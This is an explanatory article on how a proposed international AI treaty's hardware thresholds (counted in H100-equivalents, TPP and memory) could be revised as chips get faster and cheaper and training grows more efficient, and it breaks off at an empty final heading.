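# How an AI treaty could revise its hardware thresholds as chips and training methods improve

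## What does a hardware threshold in an AI treaty do?

Some proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a new AI model. During training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model does its task well. This takes an enormous amount of computation for the largest models. Inspectors need something physical to check, so these proposals have them look for the specialised chips that perform the computation. A hardware threshold, or coverage threshold, is the amount of computing hardware above which a group of chips falls under the treaty. Only owners above the threshold must declare their chips and accept monitoring.

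No such treaty is in force. If one were, its threshold would soon start to become outdated, because manufacturers keep making faster chips and researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation. Negotiators would have to agree on both a threshold and a way to revise it.

### Why count chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, has drafted a detailed treaty text of this kind. Its staff would prefer to limit what models can do, as they explain in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. But a developer learns a model's abilities only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. A limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training is easier to apply, because a developer can estimate that number before training starts and outsiders can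 check the estimate against the chips in use. The number also tracks ability, but only roughly, because a model trained with fewer operations can outperform one trained with more if it has better data or algorithms.

Computing operations leave little trace, whereas chips are hard to hide in large numbers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that developers have traditionally trained large models in huge single clusters. Drawing on earlier work, it lists four properties that make computing hardware convenient to regulate: regulators can detect it, count it and withhold it, and its supply is concentrated. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Physical inspection needs no new technology. According to *Mechanisms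 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could begin at once if governments let them into the data centres.

These advantages may shrink. Kryś, Sharma and Egan also describe newer training methods that cut communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more, which lets developers spread one training run over several sites.

### The units

A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. FLOP is the total number of these operations and measures the size of a training run, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second and measures the speed of a chip. Much confusion about AI thresholds comes from mixing up these two similar abbreviations.

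A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. The H100, an Nvidia chip on the market since 2022, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Total Processing Performance (TPP) evens out this difference by multiplying the speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length. MIRI rounds the H100's 16-bit speed to 990 trillion, and 990 times 16 gives a TPP of 15,840. The 8-bit figure is almost the same, because the speed about doubles and the bit length halves. TPP counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

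US export rules already use TPP. Under a January 2026 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reviews licence applications for chip exports to China and Macau case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set figure. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. TPP does not measure it, but it matters for training large models, as IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains.

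For a treaty, MIRI uses a more tangible unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it. The export threshold of 21,000 TPP corresponds to about 1.3 H100-equivalents in a single chip.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) presented a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, and other states would join later. It is a proposal by researchers, and no state backs it. The researchers write that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they kept that sentence in the conference version, which appeared under the same title in July 2026 (Scher,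 Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

The draft sets its coverage threshold in the definition of a "covered chip cluster", which was originally any set of AI chips with a computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second threshold, which covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), the amount in 16 H100s. A set of chips with modest speed and a lot of memory can therefore be covered because of its memory alone.

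*Article II* of a sister treaty text, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, gives examples of what falls above and below the threshold. This text keeps the original definition, without the memory measure. H100s commonly come in servers of eight. Two such servers in one building have exactly 16 chips and stay outside the treaty, but adding a third brings all three under it. One GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack system with 72 newer chips, is well over the threshold by itself, and so is every supercomputer.

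Coverage is not a ban. The owner of a covered cluster would have to keep it in a facility declared to a joint technical body and open to inspectors, but could go on owning it and using it for permitted work, such as running existing models. What the owner may train there depends on a separate set of numbers, the training limits:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without reporting it.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it.
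- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans the run. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban begins at 10^23.

These limits are low by industry standards. MIRI compares the 10^24 FLOP limit with two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), and estimates that a training run at the limit costs around a million dollars. By one estimate that MIRI cites, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models at 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, does so at 10^26 FLOP, but neither law prohibits training above its threshold.

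### From chips to training runs

The coverage threshold is a limit on speed, and the training limits are limits on a total. Time connects them:

operations in a training run = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. This share is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

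The largest cluster of H100s that the draft treaty does not cover has 16 chips. In 8-bit arithmetic, each chip performs at most about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster performs at most about 3.2 × 10^16. The notes to the draft assume 50 per cent utilisation, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. That leaves 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, or a little under 1.4 × 10^21 a day. At that rate, the cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

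The draft's two kinds of limit work together. Anyone who wanted to train a banned model outside the monitored facilities would have to use a cluster so slow that training would take two years. MIRI argues that a run that long would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it in that time.

The hardware threshold gives much weaker protection at the lower limit. An owner of 16 H100s could pass 10^22 FLOP in just over a week without on-site inspection. The owner would still have to report the run, but the hardware threshold would not help enforce this. Over the following two years, the same owner could reach a hundred times the reporting limit. The authors accept this because they think training at this scale probably poses little risk with 2025 algorithms and a ban on developing better ones.

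The result is sensitive to each term in the formula. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same cluster needs four years instead of two to reach 10^24 FLOP, although its TPP is unchanged. Lowering utilisation to 25 per cent also doubles the time. Running the same chips for four years instead of two doubles the total compute. To determine how large a training run a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents permits, someone must therefore specify how long a run could plausibly continue undetected.

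The formula does not include training efficiency, which describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If researchers found a method that needed only a tenth of the operations, sixteen H100s would take 73 days to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP using older methods, and two years to match one trained with 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would then permit a far more capable model, even though the chips and an inspector's count of them would be the same.

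The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to keep training from becoming more efficient. It would restrict research into more efficient training and allow developers in monitored runs to use only techniques from an approved list. No one would check the techniques used in unmonitored clusters, so there the draft depends on the research restrictions. MIRI describes the outcome as a gamble. The world would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with whatever illicit research follows.

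### Sixteen or sixty-four

The threshold is 16 H100s partly because that number fits the training limits and partly because it leaves ordinary people unaffected. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that much hardware. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a hobbyist would need roughly 50 to 160 ordinary machines to exceed the threshold. The 25-gigabit condition also excludes ordinary people, since almost no home has an internet connection that fast. Universities are closer to being affected, because a well-funded laboratory's cluster is about the size of 16 H100s. A lower threshold would cover more of these users. It would also require finding smaller clusters, and it is already doubtful that clusters of 16 can be found.

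One reader who commented on the draft online thought the threshold was too strict. The reader argued that the largest training runs of the time, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, had not caused a catastrophe, so a treaty could safely allow anything that falls short of them. A run of that size would take 1,981 years on 16 H100s at half their 16-bit speed, or 198 years if training methods improved tenfold. With the same improvement, a cluster four times as large would take about 50 years. If the aim is to keep the owner of a small cluster about 50 years away from a frontier model, this gives a threshold of about 64 H100s.

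The authors replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of training limit. They want to keep small clusters from reaching 10^24 FLOP, and the reader was content to keep them from reaching a total 500 times larger. They also recommended calculating in 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the reader's 50 years to 25. On the draft's own assumptions, the options compare as follows, with no allowance for better methods:

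| Unmonitored cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 H100s | 1.8 days | 6 months | 250 years |

The reply holds if 10^24 FLOP is the right place for a ban. A hardware threshold of 64 would then be too loose, because a secret six-month run would no longer stand out for its length. But the reader can still dispute the training limit, and MIRI partly concedes the point. It agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but sets the limit well below them anyway, arguing that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires and that the models of the day might already be close. Anyone who finds this too cautious will also find a hardware threshold of 16 too strict.

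The weakest part of the reader's case is the assumption that efficiency would improve only tenfold over 50 years. At the historical rate of about threefold a year that MIRI cites, that improvement would take just over two years, so the assumption is plausible only if the research ban works almost perfectly. Memory limits support the reader's case, as commenters online also pointed out, because a cluster of 16 H100s does not have enough memory for a frontier training run.

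The draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is not meant to be final, and the accompanying notes mention 8 as a possible later value. According to a footnote in *Article II*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares treats 8 as clearly safe, and 16, twice the book's limit, is likely still safe "for some time yet". These numbers are admitted guesses, and the draft lets the technical body change them unless Washington or Beijing vetoes the change.

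## What do faster chips do to a fixed threshold?

Rubin, the data-centre chip that Nvidia was bringing into full production in 2026, performs 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as the H100. Its effect on a treaty depends on the unit negotiators used for the threshold.

The MIRI draft sets its threshold as a speed, 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so faster chips do not let anyone compute more outside the treaty. But reaching that speed takes fewer chips and less money as chips improve. The treaty therefore comes to cover smaller buyers and eventually owners of ordinary machines, who will press the parties to loosen the threshold.

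By contrast, a threshold written as a number of chips allows more computing power as chips get faster. Suppose a treaty exempted anyone with up to 16 AI chips of any kind. In 2022 that would have meant 16 H100s. Sixteen Rubins are about as fast as 65 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, they would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in 83 days, while 16 H100s would take two years. A chip count would be easy for inspectors and buyers to apply, and an owner of a few chips would stay exempt, but the parties would have to keep lowering the count to get the same protection.

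MIRI chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because the number fit the training limits and would have little effect on ordinary people. The fit with the training limits depends on total computing speed, however many chips provide it, so faster chips do not change it, though more efficient training does. The effect on ordinary people depends on price, and it will stay small only while that much speed remains expensive.

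### How quickly chips improve

*What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that performance per chip has grown by roughly 60 per cent a year since 2015. At that rate, the number of chips needed to reach a fixed speed halves about every 18 months. An older Epoch study, Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found growth of 36 per cent a year. It counted only 16-bit operations and noted that new number formats and specialised circuits had brought further gains, which probably explains much of the difference. Nvidia's chips show a similar gap, with 16-bit speed growing by about 42 per cent a year and the highest TPP by about 72 per cent over the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin.

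Price matters more than speed in determining who ends up above the threshold. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined TPP of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. This ratio rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

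By those figures, chips that reach the MIRI threshold, a combined TPP of 16 H100s, cost about $450,000 at the average performance per dollar of early 2023 and about $180,000 at that of the end of 2025. If the trend continues, they will cost about $25,000 at the end of 2030, in 2025 dollars, with a confidence interval of $14,000 to $39,000. Epoch's longer series, in which performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, gives $45,000 for the same date. All these prices exclude the rest of the server.

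The cost has also fallen unevenly. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Google's TPU v6e is cheaper still and would bring the cost of reaching the threshold down to about $70,000, but Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside buyer would probably pay more.

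Energy efficiency has improved too. Epoch AI gives two inconsistent figures for it: a rate of roughly 40 per cent a year, and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies about 29 per cent. The B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which fits the lower figure better. At either rate, the power consumed by a cluster at the threshold halves every two to three years. Nvidia lists a maximum of 1,000 watts for each B200, so seven of them draw at most 7 kilowatts.

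Memory has grown at a rate closer to that of 16-bit speed than to that of TPP. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and Rubin has 288, 3.6 times as much. It therefore takes fewer chips to reach the draft's separate memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes.

### How many chips fit

The draft expresses its computing limit in two ways, as a 16-bit speed and as a TPP of 253,184. The two are equivalent for the H100 but not for several newer chips. The table gives the largest number of chips that an owner could keep together without exceeding each limit. The lowest number in each row is in bold, and it applies if the draft counts each chip at its highest TPP.

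| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Highest TPP | Memory (GB) | Chips allowed by 16-bit speed | Chips allowed by TPP | Chips allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 | **16** | **16** | **16** |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 141 | 16 | 16 | **9** |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 180 | **7** | **7** | **7** |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 54,000 | 288 | 7 | **4** | **4** |
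| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 140,000 | 288 | 3 | **1** | 4 |
| AMD MI455X | 5,000 | 161,000 | 432 | 3 | **1** | 2 |
| Google TPU 8t | – | 50,400 | 216 | – | **5** | **5** |
| Google TPU 8i | – | 40,400 | 288 | – | 6 | **4** |

The speeds come from Nvidia, AMD and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Nvidia's Rubin figures are preliminary. For the Google chips, the table's TPP is based on the 4-bit speed alone. Anyone repeating the calculation has to check whether a published speed assumes sparsity (the skipping of zeros), which TPP excludes. Nvidia advertises 36,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second for a server with eight B200s, but that figure assumes sparsity. Without it, the server's speed is 18,000 trillion, or 2,250 trillion for each chip. If the advertised figure were used, only three B200s would fit under the threshold instead of seven.

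The H200 shows why the memory limit matters. It has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same computing speed, so the original draft would have exempted 16 H200s, while the memory limit allows only nine. Google's TPU 8i, which is built for running models, also reaches the memory limit first. Rubin and AMD's MI455X reach the TPP limit first because their designers increased low-precision speed much faster than memory.

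Most buyers get chips in servers of eight. Two H100 servers stay just within the treaty's limits. One H200 server is also within them, but two exceed the memory limit. A single B200 server is over, at about 18 H100-equivalents and 1,440 gigabytes of memory. Under the same threshold, the smallest standard purchase from Nvidia's main server line has gone from half the limit to above it.

Huawei's chips, which made up roughly 6 per cent of the AI chips Epoch counted for 2025, are covered when they come in large systems. Scher and colleagues name the company's CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a covered cluster. It joins 384 chips, so it would exceed the threshold even if each chip had only a twentieth of an H100's speed.

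### What low-precision arithmetic does to the count

Chips store numbers as strings of bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed and leaves TPP unchanged. The B200 follows this rule exactly, performing 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits.

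The MIRI draft counts low-precision operations differently in its two kinds of limit. The coverage threshold is measured in TPP, which gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. For the training limits, the draft uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the plain number of operations, so a 4-bit operation counts in full. A cluster exactly at the coverage threshold, running 4-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, therefore reaches 10^24 FLOP in one year, half the time it needs with 8-bit arithmetic. It reaches the reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP in under four days.

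MIRI's estimate that an illegal training run would take two years assumes 8-bit training. If developers can train just as well with 4-bit numbers, the run would take half as long. If 4-bit training produces a worse model from the same number of operations, the developer would need extra operations to compensate, so the time saved would be smaller. This kind of speedup is unlikely to recur. According to Epoch AI, common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further.

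It is hard to say how well established 4-bit training is in 2026, but the hardware supports it. Nvidia lists a separate 4-bit training speed for Rubin, and Google's TPU 8t, a training chip, has a 4-bit speed of 12,600 trillion operations a second. Nvidia also projects that training a large model will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as B200s, which it attributes partly to faster 4-bit training. Rubin's 16-bit speed is only 1.8 times the B200's, so the projection makes little sense unless most of the arithmetic uses shorter numbers. But a manufacturer's projection does not establish that developers routinely train their largest models with 4-bit arithmetic. A treaty would be safer assuming that they can, since the hardware is already on its way to customers.

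The draft also adds up the TPP of each chip without saying which number format to use when the formats give different answers. Rubin's 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed, rather than the usual double, so one Rubin equals about 4 H100s by 16-bit speed and 8.8 by its highest TPP. As a result, the treaty would cover two Rubins if they were counted by highest TPP, but not if they were counted by 16-bit speed.

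If the treaty counts chips by their 16-bit speed, an owner could keep three Rubins unmonitored, and with 4-bit training they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven months. Counting every chip at its highest TPP would leave only one Rubin unmonitored, and it would need about 22 months. Drafters could require this by adding a sentence saying that the highest value applies.

### When would an ordinary machine cross the threshold?

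A high-end gaming card is still far below the threshold. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) gives Nvidia's RTX 5090 a 16-bit speed of 209.5 trillion operations a second, or about 0.21 H100-equivalents, and 32 gigabytes of memory. An owner would need 76 of these cards to exceed the computing limit but only 41 to exceed the memory limit. Running 41 cards at full power would draw over 23 kilowatts, so no hobbyist would exceed either limit by accident.

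The next table projects when a single card of this class would reach 1, 4 and 16 H100-equivalents. It starts from the RTX 5090's 16-bit speed in April 2026 and applies the growth rates above.

| Assumed growth | 1 H100-equivalent | 4 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year (performance per chip since 2015) | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 49 per cent a year (performance per dollar since 2023) | 2030 | 2033 | 2037 |
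| 36 per cent a year (Rahman's 16-bit estimate) | 2031 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years (performance per dollar since the early 2010s) | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 |

The two rows based on performance per dollar are probably the better guide for households. Data-centre chips became faster partly because buyers accepted much higher prices, and gamers may not do the same. In those two rows, a single card would reach the MIRI threshold between 2037 and 2041.

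These dates are rough. The growth rates all describe data-centre chips, and consumer cards may improve at a different rate. The starting point is a single 16-bit figure, which could be higher if the card were counted at its highest TPP. If that doubled the card's rating, every date would come one and a half to two and a half years earlier. Manufacturers could also keep consumer cards below a legal limit, as they have done with chips for export.

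Specialist workstations are much closer. The British retailer Scan lists the *NVIDIA DGX Station GB300*, a desktop machine built on Nvidia's GB300, which belongs to the same generation as the B300. If the machine contains one such chip running at its server speed, it equals about 2.3 H100s by 16-bit speed or 3.4 by TPP. It would already be past 1 H100-equivalent, and its successor would probably pass 4.

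If Nvidia keeps putting its current data-centre chip into a desktop machine, a one-chip workstation would reach 16 H100-equivalents between about 2029 and 2032. The earlier date assumes that the treaty counts TPP and that TPP grows 60 per cent a year, while the later date assumes that it counts 16-bit speed, growing 36 per cent a year. If the treaty counted TPP, a workstation with two Rubins would already reach the threshold, and its owner would have to move a deskside machine into a declared facility open to inspectors.

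## What does more efficient training do to a fixed threshold?

A threshold that stays at 16 H100-equivalents permits more capable models every year, because developers keep making training more efficient. They improve the algorithm, for instance by changing the model's internal design, and they improve the data by filtering out poor text or having an existing model write better examples. The parties therefore come under pressure to lower the threshold.

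Researchers express the gain as a yearly multiplier. At 3x a year, training the same model takes a third as many operations as it did the year before. Training gpt-oss-120B in 2025 took about five times as much computation as the largest run that the MIRI draft allows. At 3x a year, the largest allowed run would match gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half.

Faster chips create the opposite pressure, toward raising the threshold, because a fixed threshold covers smaller buyers as chips improve. The two pressures do not cancel out. Raising the threshold to spare small owners would let them train more capable models, and lowering it to limit capability would cover small owners sooner. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate and the parties also cut the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, the chips in a cluster at the threshold will cost about $40,000 after one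 year and $9,000 after two, down from $180,000 at the end of 2025.

### How far the threshold has to fall

Suppose that 16 H100-equivalents can train a model of a certain ability in the longest time that a secret run could plausibly last. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years the same model needs only 1/g^t of the operations. The time available has not changed, so the hardware has to shrink in the same proportion:

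threshold after t years = 16 / g^t

If training efficiency improves 3x a year, the threshold must fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two. For an annual gain of g, it reaches one H100-equivalent after log 16 / log g years, or about two and a half years at 3x.

The formula keeps capability at the level that 16 H100s could reach on the day the parties set the threshold, whether or not that level was safe. It assumes that g, utilisation, number format and the length of the longest secret run stay constant, that new methods help small runs as much as large ones, and that owners of unmonitored clusters learn of new methods as soon as everyone else does. It counts only training computation. Because the result is in H100-equivalents, faster chips do not change it.

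Efficiency gains also shorten the two-year delay the draft relies on. An owner of 16 H100s who starts today needs two years to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP by today's methods. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, an owner who waits a year for better methods needs only eight months of training and finishes four months before one who starts today.

### What researchers have measured

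The most cited figure, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The researchers assumed that the quality of methods depended only on the date, so that every laboratory had equally good methods at any moment. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since conceded that this may be a serious flaw and that the true rate could be much lower or higher. With updated data, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x.

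*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year's better methods were worth about 6 times as much computation. Models soon reach top marks on any one benchmark, or standard test, so the researchers combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability for 179 models. Only three model families had enough data to show how much ability extra computation adds when the algorithms and data stay the same. These were Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. On average, their ability rose by 0.168 points whenever computation grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Among leading models, ability at a given amount of computation rose by 0.297 points a year. Achieving that yearly gain through computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6, times as much.

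The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to measure how much ability extra computation adds. If it adds little, better methods must account for more of the progress, so the estimate goes up. Llama 2 alone implies 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20x, and statistical error widens the range to between 1x and 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

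Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, used a simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, he tracked the least computation anyone had used to reach each level between 2023 and 2025. At the median level, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average of all levels gives about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

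The estimated rate of progress ranges from 2x to about 30,000x a year, depending on the score level. The highest estimate starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. When a commenter objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the result, Scher removed both. He reports in the discussion under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. He also compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the computation, a rate of roughly 40x a year.

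Estimates from 2026 have not narrowed the range. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho gives a best guess of 10x a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues review the published estimates and use 3x a year in their calculations. They also report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out at about 2.5x a year.

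The table applies the formula to the main estimates.

| Yearly gain | What the estimate covers | Threshold after one year (H100-equivalents) | Time until it reaches 1 H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 5.3 | 2.5 years |
| 6x | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 2.7 | 1.5 years |
| 10x | All stages of training, a best guess | 1.6 | 1.2 years |
| 16x | Matching an existing score, median | 1.0 | 1 year |
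| 60x | Matching an existing score, weighted average | 0.27 | 8 months |

### Which estimate suits a treaty

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and stages of training. The 3x figure stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Scher's figures cover the years in which reasoning models appeared.

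Much of the remaining gap comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the answers of a leading one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability and needed about 3 per cent of the computation. Researchers usually leave the original model's computation out of the copy's total, so the copy looks extremely efficient. Ho and Denain's team excluded the distilled models it could identify. Scher included them because later developers will normally have existing models to learn from.

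Scher's choice makes sense for a treaty meant to stop small clusters from matching existing models. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, including ones trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, so an owner of 16 H100s could train a new model on those models' answers. That makes a rate of 16x or more quite possible, at least until the new model catches up with the older ones.

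But distillation does not give a developer abilities beyond those of the model that supplied the answers. MIRI distinguishes preventing superintelligence, its main aim, from keeping AI below the level of today's best models, which someone worried about unemployment might want. Nobody has built a superintelligence to copy, so how quickly better methods raise the ability of leading models is more relevant to MIRI's aim. Estimates of that rate are closer to 3x to 10x.

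The catch-up figures may also be too high because developers tune newer models to well-known tests and test questions end up in training data, so scores can rise faster than ability. The commenter who raised both points still thought 3x was too low, and predicted that the computation needed for one of Scher's score levels would fall about 13-fold in a year, while Scher predicted 20-fold.

### Do small clusters get the same gains?

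A method that cuts the computation for a very large training run by 90% may save much less in a small one. If so, a low threshold would weaken more slowly than the table suggests.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements one at a time from small language models and measured how much more computation the models then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Even after adding other studies' estimates for changes they could not test, such as better data, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at this scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period, 2012 to 2023.

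Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the difference to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which appeared in 2017 and is now used in nearly all language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and found that the LSTM would need 352 times as much. With the other improvements, the total gain at that scale is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1x a year.

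Cunningham and colleagues summarise these results as training efficiency gains of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x a year at the scale of leading models. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would take 6.8 years to fall to one at 1.5x a year, 3.7 years at 2.1x, and three years at 2.5x.

The slower rate applies to runs of around 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would finish such a run in under a second and would reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in nine and a half days. Even a single H100 could perform about 6 × 10^22 operations in two years. Any cluster near the threshold, though small, is therefore large enough to benefit from the faster gains, and a treaty that assumed the slower rate of 1.5x would probably tighten too slowly.

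It is less certain how much faster those gains are. The experiments went up to about 10^18 FLOP for transformers and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the result at 10^22 depends on extending both trends by several orders of magnitude. It also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which allowed the benefit of extra computation to change over time and found the effect negligible. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50-fold at large scale, while multi-query attention, a later change to the transformer, saves essentially nothing in training. Until someone repeats the experiments with larger models, 2.1x is best read as a rough lower estimate for pre-training, since it gives little weight to better data and none to post-training.

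An average of 2.1x a year also doesn't show when the gains come. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, all the improvements other than the transformer add up to about a tenfold gain. Even if they all came after 2017, that is less than 1.5x a year. For an owner whose hardware never changes, efficiency may therefore improve slowly for years and then jump when someone invents a better design. A threshold that fell at the average rate would be too strict before the jump and too loose after it.

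The measured growth in efficiency also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a common technique called mixture of experts. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because the technique saves the same factor of two at every size. Anyone measuring g for a treaty would need to compare new methods with those already in use when the threshold was set. Otherwise, the threshold would fall in response to gains that owners already had.

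### What a training count leaves out

Some of the largest recent gains came from post-training. Ho's survey for Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks as much as they would have with ten times the training computation. It cites another that individual post-training techniques are typically equivalent to a 5x to 30x increase in training computation. A tenfold improvement would immediately cut the threshold in the formula from 16 to 1.6. Developers publish little about how much computation they use in post-training, so nobody has a reliable yearly rate for these gains.

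Sixteen H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP, the draft's lower limit for further training of older models, in 73 days. The hardware threshold therefore protects much less against improving an existing model than against training a new one, and a 73-day run would not be long enough to attract attention.

A model can also give better answers if it works on each question for longer, but this uses computation that a training count does not include. Scher's estimates count only training, mostly pre-training, yet he scores reasoning models at their highest effort. Part of his 16x to 60x therefore comes from moving computation from training to use. He considers this a minor problem because running a model is cheap compared with what a determined criminal could spend. He cites a study in which developing a working software exploit with language models cost about $24.

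The hardware threshold somewhat limits how much models can be used, since an unmonitored cluster can perform only so many operations a day, whether for training or for running a model. But lowering the threshold to offset better training methods would do little about an existing model that runs on a few chips.

MIRI added its memory limit in April 2026 because a developer could spread one training run over many small sites, each below the computing threshold.

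### Can a treaty slow the gains down?

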